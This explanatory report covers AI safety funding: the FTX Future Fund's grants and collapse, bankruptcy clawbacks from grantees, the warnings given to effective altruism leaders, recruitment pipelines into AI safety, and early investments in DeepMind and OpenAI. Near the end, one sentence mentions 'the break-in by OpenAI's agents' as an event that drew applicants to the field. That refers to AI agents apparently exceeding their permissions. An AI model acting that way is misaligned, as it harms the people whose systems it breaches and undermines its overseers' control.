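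### What the fund chose, and how much went to AI

The figures below run to mid-June 2022. Because of rounding, the columns don't add up exactly.

| Method | Grants and investments | Total | Average | Amount for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $390,000 | $5 million |
| Staff's own choices | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | $5 million |
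| All | 262 | $132 million | $500,000 | $20 million |

The fund had promised to test decentralised giving, but its staff chose where more than half of the money went. Their two largest grants were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy and $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Beckstead and MacAskill advised Longview and were trustees of the Centre. The team expected that the best staff-chosen projects would mostly have been funded by someone else, so these may have been reasonable grants, but people who help to run an organisation are badly placed to judge how much money it should get.

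AI received 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money. Its $20 million was less than the totals for the effective altruism movement ($34 million) and for biological risks and recovery from catastrophes ($30 million). Regrantors gave more than a third of their money to AI, while the staff gave 7% of theirs. The AI total leaves out some indirect support, such as $2 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. Still, $20 million was a lot for this small field. In under four months, the Future Fund had committed two-thirds as much to AI as Open Philanthropy had granted in an average year from 2015 to 2021 (about $31 million).

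The largest AI grant described in the update was $5 million for Ought, which was building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. Ought hoped that people could supervise more capable AI by checking how it reached an answer as well as the answer. The mathematician Lionel Levine of Cornell University applied through the open call and won $1.5 million to work with students and collaborators on the theory of AI alignment. The team said it might not have considered this project without the call. A regrant of up to $250,000, about five times what AI Impacts had won in the 2015 competition, let the group repeat a 2016 survey that asked researchers when AI would outperform people.

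### Prizes for changing the fund's mind

On 23 September the team offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its beliefs about AI. It thought others had not examined those beliefs closely enough, and that being wrong about them could waste hundreds of millions of dollars. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) defined AGI roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, and listed three probabilities.

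| Claim | Probability | $500,000 for moving it to |
|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and dies out or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% |
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% |

The $1.5 million prizes were for entries that moved either of the first two probabilities below 3% or above 75%. The probabilities were Beckstead's own, and the fund would decide whether an entry had changed them. Entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake, so a panel of forecasters with good records could award smaller prizes to entries the fund had wrongly passed over.

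A reader of the announcement on the EA Forum pointed out that the team had said it might be right about AI in general but focusing on the wrong part of the problem, yet none of the listed prizes could go to an argument showing this. The reader also thought it would be easier to change the team's estimate of what solving the problem would cost. A tenfold change in that estimate would affect the value of AI grants as much as lowering the 15% to 1.5%. The FTX Future Fund replied that it had started with questions it could judge fairly cleanly. The criticism is sound, because a donor who asks only about the size of a danger ignores how tractable it is.

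### Money promised and money paid

By 1 September the fund had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) treats the $160 million as the staff's share and adds over $50 million from regrantors. The lower total fits the June update better, because the fund had by then made $132 million of grants and investments and expected to make another $25 million soon, for a total of $157 million.

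The Future Fund had paid out less than the $160 million it had promised. The FTX Foundation said in October that it had given $140 million so far, including $90 million from the Future Fund. The New York Times could not tell how much of this had reached recipients and how much was due in later instalments. Even if the whole $90 million had arrived, about $70 million of the Future Fund's promised money remained unpaid.

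### November 2022

On 2 November the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda's assets included a large amount of FTT, a token FTX had created. FTT was valuable only while people trusted FTX, so a loss of confidence would hurt both companies. On 6 November the head of Binance, a larger exchange, announced that the company would sell its FTT, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX halted withdrawals on 8 November. Binance provisionally agreed to buy FTX that day but pulled out the next.

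All five members of the Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November. In *The FTX Future Fund Team Has Resigned* (Beckstead, 2022), they told grantees that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". They could no longer process grants, but offered to look for ways to help grantees in a personal capacity. The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior* quotes their "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had paid for the fund. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. MacAskill wrote that day that he was ashamed if the goodwill Bankman-Fried had gained from effective altruism had "laundered fraud".

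Academics as well as members of the movement were waiting for money. The American Bankruptcy Institute counted at least 20 researchers at top universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and over $13 million in awards to university projects. Beckstead told prize entrants that they were very unlikely to be paid, and suggested they save their work for an Open Philanthropy contest. That contest offered a total of $225,000 for six winners, less than half of a single $500,000 Future Fund prize, and received 135 entries.

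Bankman-Fried's other charities stopped paying too. Building a Stronger Future, a separate non-profit, had promised the news organisation ProPublica $5 million for reporting on pandemics and biological threats. ProPublica had received a third of the money when the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were put on hold. It told its staff it would find other funding to continue the work.

### The fraud

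Bankman-Fried had told FTX's customers that their money was safe while he moved billions of dollars to Alameda and falsified records to hide the transfers. He spent customers' money on property, political donations and investments. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, 2026). Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that Kaplan had kept out evidence that his investments were sound and that people would eventually get their money back. In June 2026 the appeals court upheld the conviction and an order to forfeit $11 billion. It reasoned that he had defrauded customers as soon as he sent their money to Alameda, however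 firmly he believed that he could return it (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026).

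## What the FTX collapse cost the field

When FTX went bankrupt, some of the Future Fund's grantees were still waiting for money their plans depended on. Others had received their grants and now had to worry that FTX's lawyers would demand the money back.

### How a bankruptcy estate recovers gifts

In the United States, a bankrupt company's property goes into an estate, and the estate's managers use it to pay the people the company owes. They can also sue to recover some of the money the company paid out before it failed, which lawyers call a clawback.

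One rule lets a bankrupt company's estate recover payments that the company made on its debts in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, so that a failing company can't favour some creditors over others. This rule is hard to apply to grants, because a gift doesn't usually repay a debt. A broader rule covers "fraudulent transfers", though the recipient may be innocent. The estate can recover a payment if the company made it to cheat creditors, or if the company was insolvent and got too little in return. Federal law covers payments made up to two years before the bankruptcy, and state laws often go back four. A charity gives its donor almost nothing that creditors could sell, so it has a weak defence if the donor was insolvent.

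The estate's complaint against Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure listed six transfers between March and October 2022. All six were made within two years of the bankruptcy, but only the last three were within 90 days.

A 1998 law protects charities that receive ordinary donations from individuals. It doesn't cover donations from companies, or gifts made to defraud creditors. Habryka thought Congress should extend it to cover donations from companies. A commenter replied that a broad exemption would encourage failing companies to give their assets away instead of paying their debts. He also pointed out that the charity had at least got some work out of the money, while the victims had got nothing.

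In February 2023 FTX asked people who had received its money to return it by the end of the month and threatened legal action. Grantees could return the money, negotiate, or wait, since the estate had two years from the bankruptcy to sue. For *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, Howcroft (2023) spoke to a lawyer whom about a dozen grantees had contacted. These grantees had received between $100,000 and $2 million each. None the lawyer had spoken to had yet received a formal demand, and many planned to "sit tight".

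Most people with small grants avoided being sued by waiting, because suing them would have cost the estate more than it recovered. White reports in *Not just one bad apple* that the estate filed more than 30 suits in a few days of November 2024, just before the deadline. Several were against non-profits and political committees. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* said grantees should now be safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had agreed to extend the deadline. One commenter thought he could still face a claim under New Zealand law for six years but was not very worried. Another had given all of a small grant to anti-poverty charities.

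### Who paid the money back

| Recipient | FTX money at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures US | $22.5 million from 2022, $2.7 million from 2018–19 | Paid all of the 2022 money; the estate dropped the rest |
| Effective Ventures UK | $4.2 million from 2022 | Paid all of it |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million | The estate sought a subpoena in October 2023 |
| Lightcone | About $4 million in grants | Paid $1.7 million after the estate sued |
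| GiveWell | $1.5 million, through another fund | Paid $625,000 |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | $1.25 million | Returned it, less costs |

Effective Ventures, the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, consisted of a British and an American charity. Together they paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) gives only $4,246,503 because the commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, examined only the British charity.

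A commenter who had read the court papers thought the American charity had probably decided it had no workable defence for the 2022 gifts. The estate's case for recovering the older gifts was weaker, since some dated from more than four years before the bankruptcy, when it was less clear that Alameda was insolvent. Most of the money given to the American charity had been for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, and about $750,000 had been for LTFF. Effective Ventures said the settlement used either FTX's own money or money from donors who had agreed to pay for it, so new donations would not go to the estate.

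BERI also settled with the estate and returned its FTX money. GiveWell had already passed its share on to charities when FTX failed. It paid the estate from its unrestricted funds, which ensured that the estate would not pursue those charities. The Center for AI Safety was the AI group with the most at stake. FTX's lawyers wanted information about its payments as part of their search for assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023).

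ARC, which does research on AI alignment, said in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that its grant money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law required. ARC had spent little of the grant and had other supporters willing to replace it. It acknowledged that whether to return the money was a harder question for groups that had already spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started.

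Lightcone was one of those groups. It had spent nearly all of its $4 million on LessWrong, on a forum for alignment research, and on shared offices. Habryka offered the estate about $700,000, which it rejected without a counter-offer. He had ignored some of the estate's messages on the advice of every lawyer he interviewed, and later called this "kind of a mistake". Open Philanthropy declined to pay for a settlement. Habryka reported in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024) that Tallinn and an associated company had helped Lightcone pay the $1.7 million settlement. Tallinn treated the help as an advance on his later donations, which he planned to halve until he had held back $1.29 million. Legal fees came to another 15% of what FTX had given.

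By May 2024, the moral case for returning FTX grants had become less clear. Most customers expected to receive about 118% of their claims, according to Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024). But the claims were based on November 2022 prices, so customers who had held bitcoin missed its later rise. Some customers had also sold their claims for a few cents on the dollar to hedge funds and other investors, who now stood to gain the most. ARC had said in 2022 that it might reconsider returning its grant if customers unexpectedly recovered their money, but it returned the grant anyway.

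### The shortage of 2022 and 2023

Korbinian Kettnaker began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, expecting $158,000 from the Future Fund. The money had not arrived when FTX failed. His college gave him until 31 January to replace it, and he left the next day. Researchers who never applied for a grant because the money had run out are harder to trace, since they left no record.

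The Future Fund left about $70 million of its promises unpaid, but AI safety lost more in future grants it had expected. At its early pace, the fund would have given AI nearly $70 million a year, though Bankman-Fried could not have honestly afforded such giving for long.

Other funders could replace only part of the money. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people whose FTX grants had fallen through. It also paused most new longtermist commitments while it decided how far to raise its funding standards, so the collapse affected applicants who had never dealt with FTX.

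Lightcone's budget fell from $8 million a year to $3 million. Donations of $1 million each from Buterin and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb in 2023 helped it survive. The Future Fund never paid directly for Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference venue in Berkeley, but FTX had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, which left it with commitments that were hard to reverse. Lightcone completed the $16.5 million purchase of the property a week before the bankruptcy and spent about $6 million on renovation. The interest alone came to $1 million a year.

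FTX was only partly to blame for Lightcone's troubles. Good Ventures later stopped accepting Open Philanthropy's recommendations to fund Lightcone, which Habryka attributed to concern for Moskovitz's reputation.

### What the movement's leaders had heard

Several people had warned leading effective altruists about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019, before he was famous. The main account, TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (March 2023), is based on documents and interviews with seven people.

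In April 2018 four Alameda executives, including Mac Aulay, confronted Bankman-Fried and asked him to resign. A document they had prepared accused him of "gross negligence", misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. He refused, and all four left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. Around that time Mac Aulay and others told MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky that he was dishonest and unethical in business, according to four people who knew of the conversations. At least three people warned MacAskill personally. One leader wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor".

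Semafor reported in *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) that trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism considered allegations against Bankman-Fried in 2018 and took no action. He sat on the board of the Centre's American arm until 2019. In 2022 Beckstead was running the Future Fund, which gave about $33 million to organisations connected with MacAskill.

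Nobody who gave these warnings told TIME that they had foreseen the fraud or reported a specific crime. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, by a former Alameda employee, points out that people who left before FTX existed could not have known first-hand how it later treated customers' money. Readers of MacAskill's later account disagreed about how serious the early signs were. One thought that mixing different pools of money and misleading investors both pointed to fraud. Another replied that a firm trading with its own money does not need to keep separate pools, so the mixing suggested incompetence, though the reply does not explain the alleged lies to investors.

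Professional investors also missed the fraud, but effective altruists had heard from Bankman-Fried's former colleagues. Without proving a crime, they could have asked for independent directors at the FTX Foundation, or for an endowment separate from his companies. After US prosecutors charged another donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo, in 2020, the Centre had also promised a policy for checking donors.

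MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an investigation that Effective Ventures had commissioned. Karnofsky did not respond. A year later, MacAskill wrote in *Personal reflections on FTX* that his lawyers had told him to stay silent. He had a post ready by March 2023, but recalled the investigators saying they might resign if he published it, because it could influence other witnesses.

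MacAskill also explained why he had introduced Bankman-Fried to Musk, who was buying Twitter in 2022. Musk had pledged to give away at least half his fortune, which would have come to more than $100 billion, and MacAskill wanted that money to go to good causes. That explains why he wanted to stay in touch with Musk, but not why he answered "Very much so!" when Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried.

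### The investigations and the break-up of Effective Ventures

The law firm Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures acknowledged that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern. But it published Mintz's conclusion without the report, to protect witnesses' confidences and its own legal privileges. Outsiders still can't tell what the investigators learned about the warnings, or whether leaders had handled them reasonably.

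The Charity Commission opened its own inquiry in December 2022. One of the British charity's trustees was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The Commission did not name them, but Beckstead and MacAskill, respectively, held these positions. It found that people could not always tell whether the two were acting for the charity or for the foundation. Until October 2022, the charity did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest. It had also failed to follow its own financial policies as it grew, and had no dedicated finance team until 2022. Its income had tripled in a year to £55.7 million, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* (2024).

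The Commission found no evidence that the two trustees had acted against the charity's interests or that the charity had failed to manage a conflict of interest over FTX's money. It praised the other trustees for acting quickly after the collapse to set the FTX money aside and keep the two men out of decisions about the bankruptcy. Both men later resigned. Effective Ventures (2024) said the inquiry had found "no wrongdoing". The Commission did not use those words, and its findings describe a charity that had neglected basic controls and then corrected them.

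Effective Ventures hired more finance and legal staff, checked donors more carefully and wrote clearer rules on conflicts of interest. In December 2023 it announced that its projects would become separate organisations with their own leaders and boards. The British charity planned to close in 2025 and sell a property for £17 million, according to Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024).

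Legally separating the projects limits the damage that one project's donor can do to the others. While 80,000 Hours and the Centre shared a legal parent, a claim over a gift to one could threaten both. But separate boards might not have responded differently in 2018, when trustees heard the allegations and did nothing. A commenter on MacAskill's post noted that most charities in a scandal have to satisfy a range of donors, whereas Effective Ventures depended mainly on Open Philanthropy, which was part of the movement.

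### What members and the public thought

Effective altruists lost trust in their leaders more than in the movement. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* found in December 2022 that satisfaction with the community had fallen slightly but was still positive on average. About half of respondents said the crisis had made them concerned about the movement's central organisations and their leaders, and over 30% had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leadership. More respondents thought the community had responded well to the crisis (47%) than badly (21%).

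A year after the collapse, trust in the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy was slightly lower than in the first month, according to *Updates on community health survey results*, published in March 2024. Of the respondents, 46% wanted the community to change more because of FTX, and 41% thought the community had a leadership vacuum.

The evidence about outsiders is more reassuring. In June 2023 the Centre's *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* combined surveys of members, students and the general public, and concluded that overall attitudes had not changed much. Organisers of university groups rated their worry at 3.8 out of 10. Few members of the public had heard of effective altruism, so most probably had no opinion of it for FTX to change.

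A critic commented under the Centre's summary that a wider range of data showed a "clear and sizable deterioration". The Centre and the critic could both be right, because people may keep a good opinion of a movement while giving it less time or money. Surveys of members also miss anyone who has left, and responses to the movement's regular survey fell by more than a third between 2022 and 2024. Less publicity for the survey could explain some of that fall, but the fall fits the critic's account better than the Centre's.

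### Did AI safety suffer?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Interest in AI then rose so quickly that it is hard to tell how the scandal alone would have affected AI safety.

LessWrong offers a partial test because it covers AI more than any other subject and is less closely tied to effective altruism than the EA Forum or 80,000 Hours. Its traffic peaked in 2023, which Habryka attributes largely to ChatGPT and two articles by Yudkowsky. He believes FTX's collapse reduced traffic to nearly everything associated with effective altruism, but hurt LessWrong much less than the other two. He gives no figures for those two, and he was raising money for LessWrong when he made the claim. Even if he is right, LessWrong may have done better because it was further from the scandal or because it had more to offer new readers worried about AI.

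Among effective altruists, support for work on AI risk rose between 2022 and 2024, while trust in the movement's leaders stayed low. People could take up AI safety without joining the movement, through groups devoted only to AI. But AI safety was still linked to Bankman-Fried. When Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex" in 2025, the research he relied on still counted Bankman-Fried among the complex's donors.

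Funding recovered faster than trust did. Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to AI safety and related field-building in 2024, far more than the Future Fund would have supplied at its early pace. But the field still lacked a second large funder with its own network of regrantors, so after November 2022 a researcher whom Open Philanthropy turned down had no comparable funder to apply to.

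## Recruiting people, from effective altruism groups to AI safety groups

Many of the people AI safety funders support entered the field through programmes those funders had paid for. Coefficient Giving's recruitment team makes up a third of its AI grantmaking staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to Bergal (2026), *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Before 2022, students usually came to AI safety through effective altruism groups. Groups focused only on AI have since taken over much of that role.

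### From a student group to a job

Bergal describes a Harvard student named Gabe, who received a copy of *The Precipice* as a freshman and joined a handful of people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. He attended a long workshop in California, learned interpretability at a bootcamp and applied for an internship at Redwood Research. He later led Harvard's AI safety group and eventually joined OpenAI.

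Recruits typically join a student group, take a reading course, go to a conference or workshop, get career advice and work under a mentor before finding a job, though few people take every step. Open Philanthropy helped pay for nearly all of these steps.

The larger student groups rent offices, hold retreats and pay their organisers. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023) lists $550,000 for outreach to Harvard students, and Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024) lists $1,170,000 for the running costs of the Harvard and MIT groups. Open Philanthropy recommended another $151,678 to lease an office for the Harvard group. In autumn 2022 the two groups enrolled about 130 people in their introductory course. If they enrolled that many in both terms of an academic year, and the $1,170,000 lasted one year, the grant would come to $4,500 per participant,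 though it also paid for work with more advanced students.

Online courses are much cheaper. Effective altruists in Cambridge ran one on AI alignment in 2022 for £440 per student, and it grew into BlueDot Impact. Its courses are free and take 25 to 40 hours.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of Open Philanthropy's largest grantees for this work, runs the EA Global conferences. Good Ventures also paid $441,000 for a series of student workshops on AI and biotechnology. Kairos, an organisation that supports AI safety groups, considers short workshops the best way to get people who already know about AI safety to start working on it full-time. The careers group 80,000 Hours, another grantee, offers free advice and a job board.

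MATS, the largest of these grantees that offer research placements, pairs each participant with an experienced researcher. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 63 participants and 20 mentors. It paid participants $30 an hour, or $1,200 for a 40-hour week, and had other costs. If a participant then finds a job at a non-profit, Coefficient Giving may pay that salary too.

### Does recruitment work?

Bergal argues that someone who persuades one equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety has roughly doubled what their own career would achieve. Bergal adds that this case for recruitment depends on whether recruiters can change what talented people do.

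In 2023 her team asked 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on catastrophic risks which four things had most influenced their careers.

| Influence | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| EA Global and related conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| MATS | 2% |
| The online course that BlueDot took over | 2% |

In all, 60% named something the team was funding. MATS and the online course probably did badly because they were new.

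The team chose respondents whose careers already looked promising, so the survey can't show how many other students joined the same groups and then did something else, or disliked what they heard and left. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose gives a similar warning about an earlier Open Philanthropy survey of about 200 people in 2020. Of the credit those respondents gave to local and university groups, 40% to 55% went to groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard. But Open Philanthropy had mostly invited people it or its advisers knew, who may be unusually likely to have studied at those universities.

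Several organisations can also take credit for the same person. In a 2022 survey of people who used 80,000 Hours, 59% said CEA had influenced their plans as well. If both report the same person as a success, one career counts twice, just as one donation can count several times in funders' totals.

A better test is to follow everyone who starts a programme, as the organisers of the 2022 alignment course did with the 342 people they accepted. At the start, 18 were working on AI safety, and two years later 123 were. But 85 of the additional 105 had already said when they applied that they wanted to work in the field. The organisers believe most of the other 20 would not have entered it without the course.

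The course cost about £150,000, or roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 and £7,500 for each of the 20. Even £7,500 is cheap for a new researcher, if the organisers are right about the 20. But ChatGPT came out during those two years and drew many people to AI without any course. The organisers could test whether the course made the difference by checking how many of the 108 applicants they turned down now work on AI safety.

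BlueDot Impact's more recent claim, that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, is harder to accept as stated. BlueDot also says that it has more than 10,000 alumni and that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, which would be a large part of the field. Either BlueDot defines an impactful role broadly, or the 25% refers to a smaller group of graduates.

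MATS's record is hard to interpret because the programme is so selective. It received about 2,200 applications for its summer programme and made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026), and many of the people it chose would probably have done well anyway. MATS found that 61% of the participants who stayed on for an extension in spring 2024 were working full-time on AI safety within five months. In another survey, 78% of those asked said that their published research "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but that figure combines the two answers. MATS warns that successful alumni are the most likely to answer its surveys, and treats the results as an upper bound.

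There is fairly good evidence that these programmes help interested people enter the field sooner, but much weaker evidence that they create that interest.

### Why students formed separate AI groups

Students founded the Harvard AI Safety Team in spring 2022, according to The Harvard Crimson. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that in three months that autumn, a weekly paper-reading group of about 15 students grew into two large organisations. More than 230 people applied for the introductory course and 130 enrolled, but only about 60 were still attending near the end. The organisers presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem, and only secondarily as a way to do good. They later found that some of the most popular technical material came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many participants had dropped out.

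This growth probably started because AI safety appealed to students whom effective altruism did not reach. It began before FTX failed and before ChatGPT came out, so neither can have started it. In *AI safety field building vs EA CB*, a 2023 post, an organiser who had run groups at Stanford and MIT reported that AI programmes at MIT drew about five times as many applications as effective altruism programmes with similar publicity. About two dozen winners and top performers from international competitions took part in the AI programmes, but very few joined the effective altruism ones. He saw similar but slightly smaller ratios at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge.

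ChatGPT then made the subject widely familiar. The damage to effective altruism's reputation seems to have mattered more to organisers than to students. The same organiser found that FTX had affected top students' opinions much less than he expected, because most of them saw it as a story about cryptocurrency. But McCurdy (2024), who headed CEA's work with groups, recalled in *Rekindling the Fire* that working for effective altruism had come to feel "a bit low-status". She had considered moving to AI safety. Others did move, including the student who moderated *Community building in effective altruism (panel discussion)*, who had gone from leading Stanford's effective altruism group to leading its AI alignment group.

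Funders' preferences are a weaker explanation. Open Philanthropy's money let the AI groups rent offices and hire people, but it could not have made five times as many students apply. McCurdy also said that by 2024 grantmakers were more enthusiastic about effective altruism groups than their organisers realised. Funders probably made the AI groups larger and more permanent than they would otherwise have been.

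### 80,000 Hours and CEA go different ways

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but still studied careers in many other fields. In March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on AI. Bowerman (2025) explained in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that this was partly because companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030 and people could still influence the laws and norms that would govern it. The group kept its old articles online and continued to list jobs unrelated to AI, but planned little or no new research on such careers.

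80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) calls the decision a bet and accepts that it will leave other causes more neglected. After January 2026 the group changed its forecast for AGI from "by 2030" to "within the next decade", because it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. A delay of a few years weakens the argument that there was no time to cover anything else, but it doesn't undermine the decision. Coefficient Giving also funds Probably Good, which advises people on a wider range of careers.

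CEA instead separated the two kinds of work. In December 2023 it was setting up a project for AI safety groups, and it planned to make the project independent within about six months. In *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, Covarrubias (2023) explained that these groups needed technical training and different publicity, and that CEA's existing programme for organisers was too closely identified with effective altruism. The project became Kairos in mid-2024. A year later Open Philanthropy also gave Kairos the job of funding AI safety student groups, as Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. CEA continued to support groups that compare causes, and McCurdy argued that people had "overcorrected" towards AI.

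### What the AI groups might lose

The organiser from Stanford and MIT pointed out that many people who work full-time on AI risk are not motivated mainly by altruism towards strangers or future generations. A group that asks students to accept effective altruism first will lose people like them. *Why EA community building*, which defends the older groups, concedes that effective altruists may trust one another too readily, so important work could go better if they were not an overwhelming majority of those doing it.

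*The soul of EA is in trouble* argues against the change. Effective altruism groups were supposed to ask which problem matters most, and to welcome anyone who could show that it was not AI, but a group that starts with AI has no reason to ask that question. Even within AI safety, someone has to judge whether a project reduces the risk of catastrophe or only sounds as if it does. The essay criticises BlueDot for an introductory reading that covered copyright and discrimination before catastrophic risks, and its writer had met graduates who seemed unaware that existential risk was a concern at all.

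Koehler, of 80,000 Hours, agreed that some signs were worrying, but thought it would always be hard to pursue one goal with enough focus while staying open to changing it. The older effective altruism groups may not have been very good at comparing causes either. A former organiser at Columbia University complained in *University EA groups need fixing* that members of his group did very little of this, and suspected that many deferred to organisations such as 80,000 Hours. If that was typical, AI groups have given up less than their critics fear. But the critics' larger worry remains, that a movement made up of AI specialists will be slow to notice if the case for AI safety turns out to be wrong.

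Recruiters may also supply companies with people who make AI more powerful. BlueDot advertises that its alumni work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 80,000 Hours describes AI companies as places where an employee could do a lot of accidental harm. The organiser from Stanford and MIT guessed that a student group could do good overall even if it sent ten typical researchers into capabilities work for each one it sent into safety. He thought so many people already wanted to build AI that a few more would make little difference. That may be true of typical researchers, but it is less convincing for the competition winners his groups were proud of attracting, since a company can't easily replace an exceptional researcher.

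### Recruitment up to 2026

Effective altruism's own courses seem to have shrunk first. According to Longterm Wiki, 291 people in the Netherlands completed its introductory programme in 2022 and 212 in 2023, and organisers noticed students moving towards AI safety. The decline was not universal. McCurdy reported that the rate of new Giving What We Can pledges had doubled in July 2024.

AI programmes have grown much faster. BlueDot Impact trained 900 people in 2023 and, according to its *About us* page, more than 10,000 in total by 2026. Kairos went from supporting 15 student organisers a term to more than 100. Its remote research programme, SPAR, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many of the extra applications were weak, but the number of strong ones also rose. Many applicants said that recent events, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents,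 had prompted their interest. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative found AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities, so there is room for more.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years. Kairos has traced about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes, and believes it was mainly responsible for a large share of those moves. It also thinks the field now has a greater shortage of people who can start and run projects than of researchers.

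Kairos once expected even its most promising recruits to need one to three years before they did useful work. It now estimates five to nine months, mainly because people feel more urgency. Some have left well-paid jobs, and others have dropped out of university. Finishing a degree may look like a waste of time to a student who expects AGI within two or three years. But if AGI arrives in the early 2030s, which 80,000 Hours now considers more likely, that student would have had time to graduate first.

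## Investments in AI companies and the donations they now fund

Several companies that now hire safety researchers raised early money from people who feared what those companies might build. Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI. Critics say this money helped start the AI race that the funders wanted to make safer. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its founders and staff have promised to give away shares worth far more than all earlier spending on AI safety.

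### DeepMind

In March 2009, the year before DeepMind started, Tallinn talked with Yudkowsky for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco's airport, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He later invested in AI companies because he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". If a start-up was going to find investors anyway, he wanted at least one of them to press for caution.

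He sat on DeepMind's board, but his fund joined only the second and third rounds of investment and ended up with about 1% of the company. Peter Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, held 4,490,487 of the 16,406,358 shares, about 27%, when Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, according to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. Each of the three founders held fewer shares, though together they held slightly more. At the reported price of $600 million, Founders Fund would have received about $164 million, roughly 100 times what Thiel's foundation gave MIRI.

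### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

OpenAI was still a non-profit when it asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a bigger proposal, and in March 2017 it recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. As part of the deal, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. The $30 million total was about as much as Open Philanthropy gave to AI risk in an average year from 2015 to 2021.

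Open Philanthropy (2017) expected to gain more from its partnership with OpenAI than from anything the money would buy. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. It knew of two companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, that were clearly trying to build such AI and were among the leaders in research. It thought working closely with one of them might make safety research a respectable career and help it react to events it could not foresee. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

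OpenAI at first stressed that it would distribute AI broadly, while Open Philanthropy thought it might become important to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement between the two organisations.

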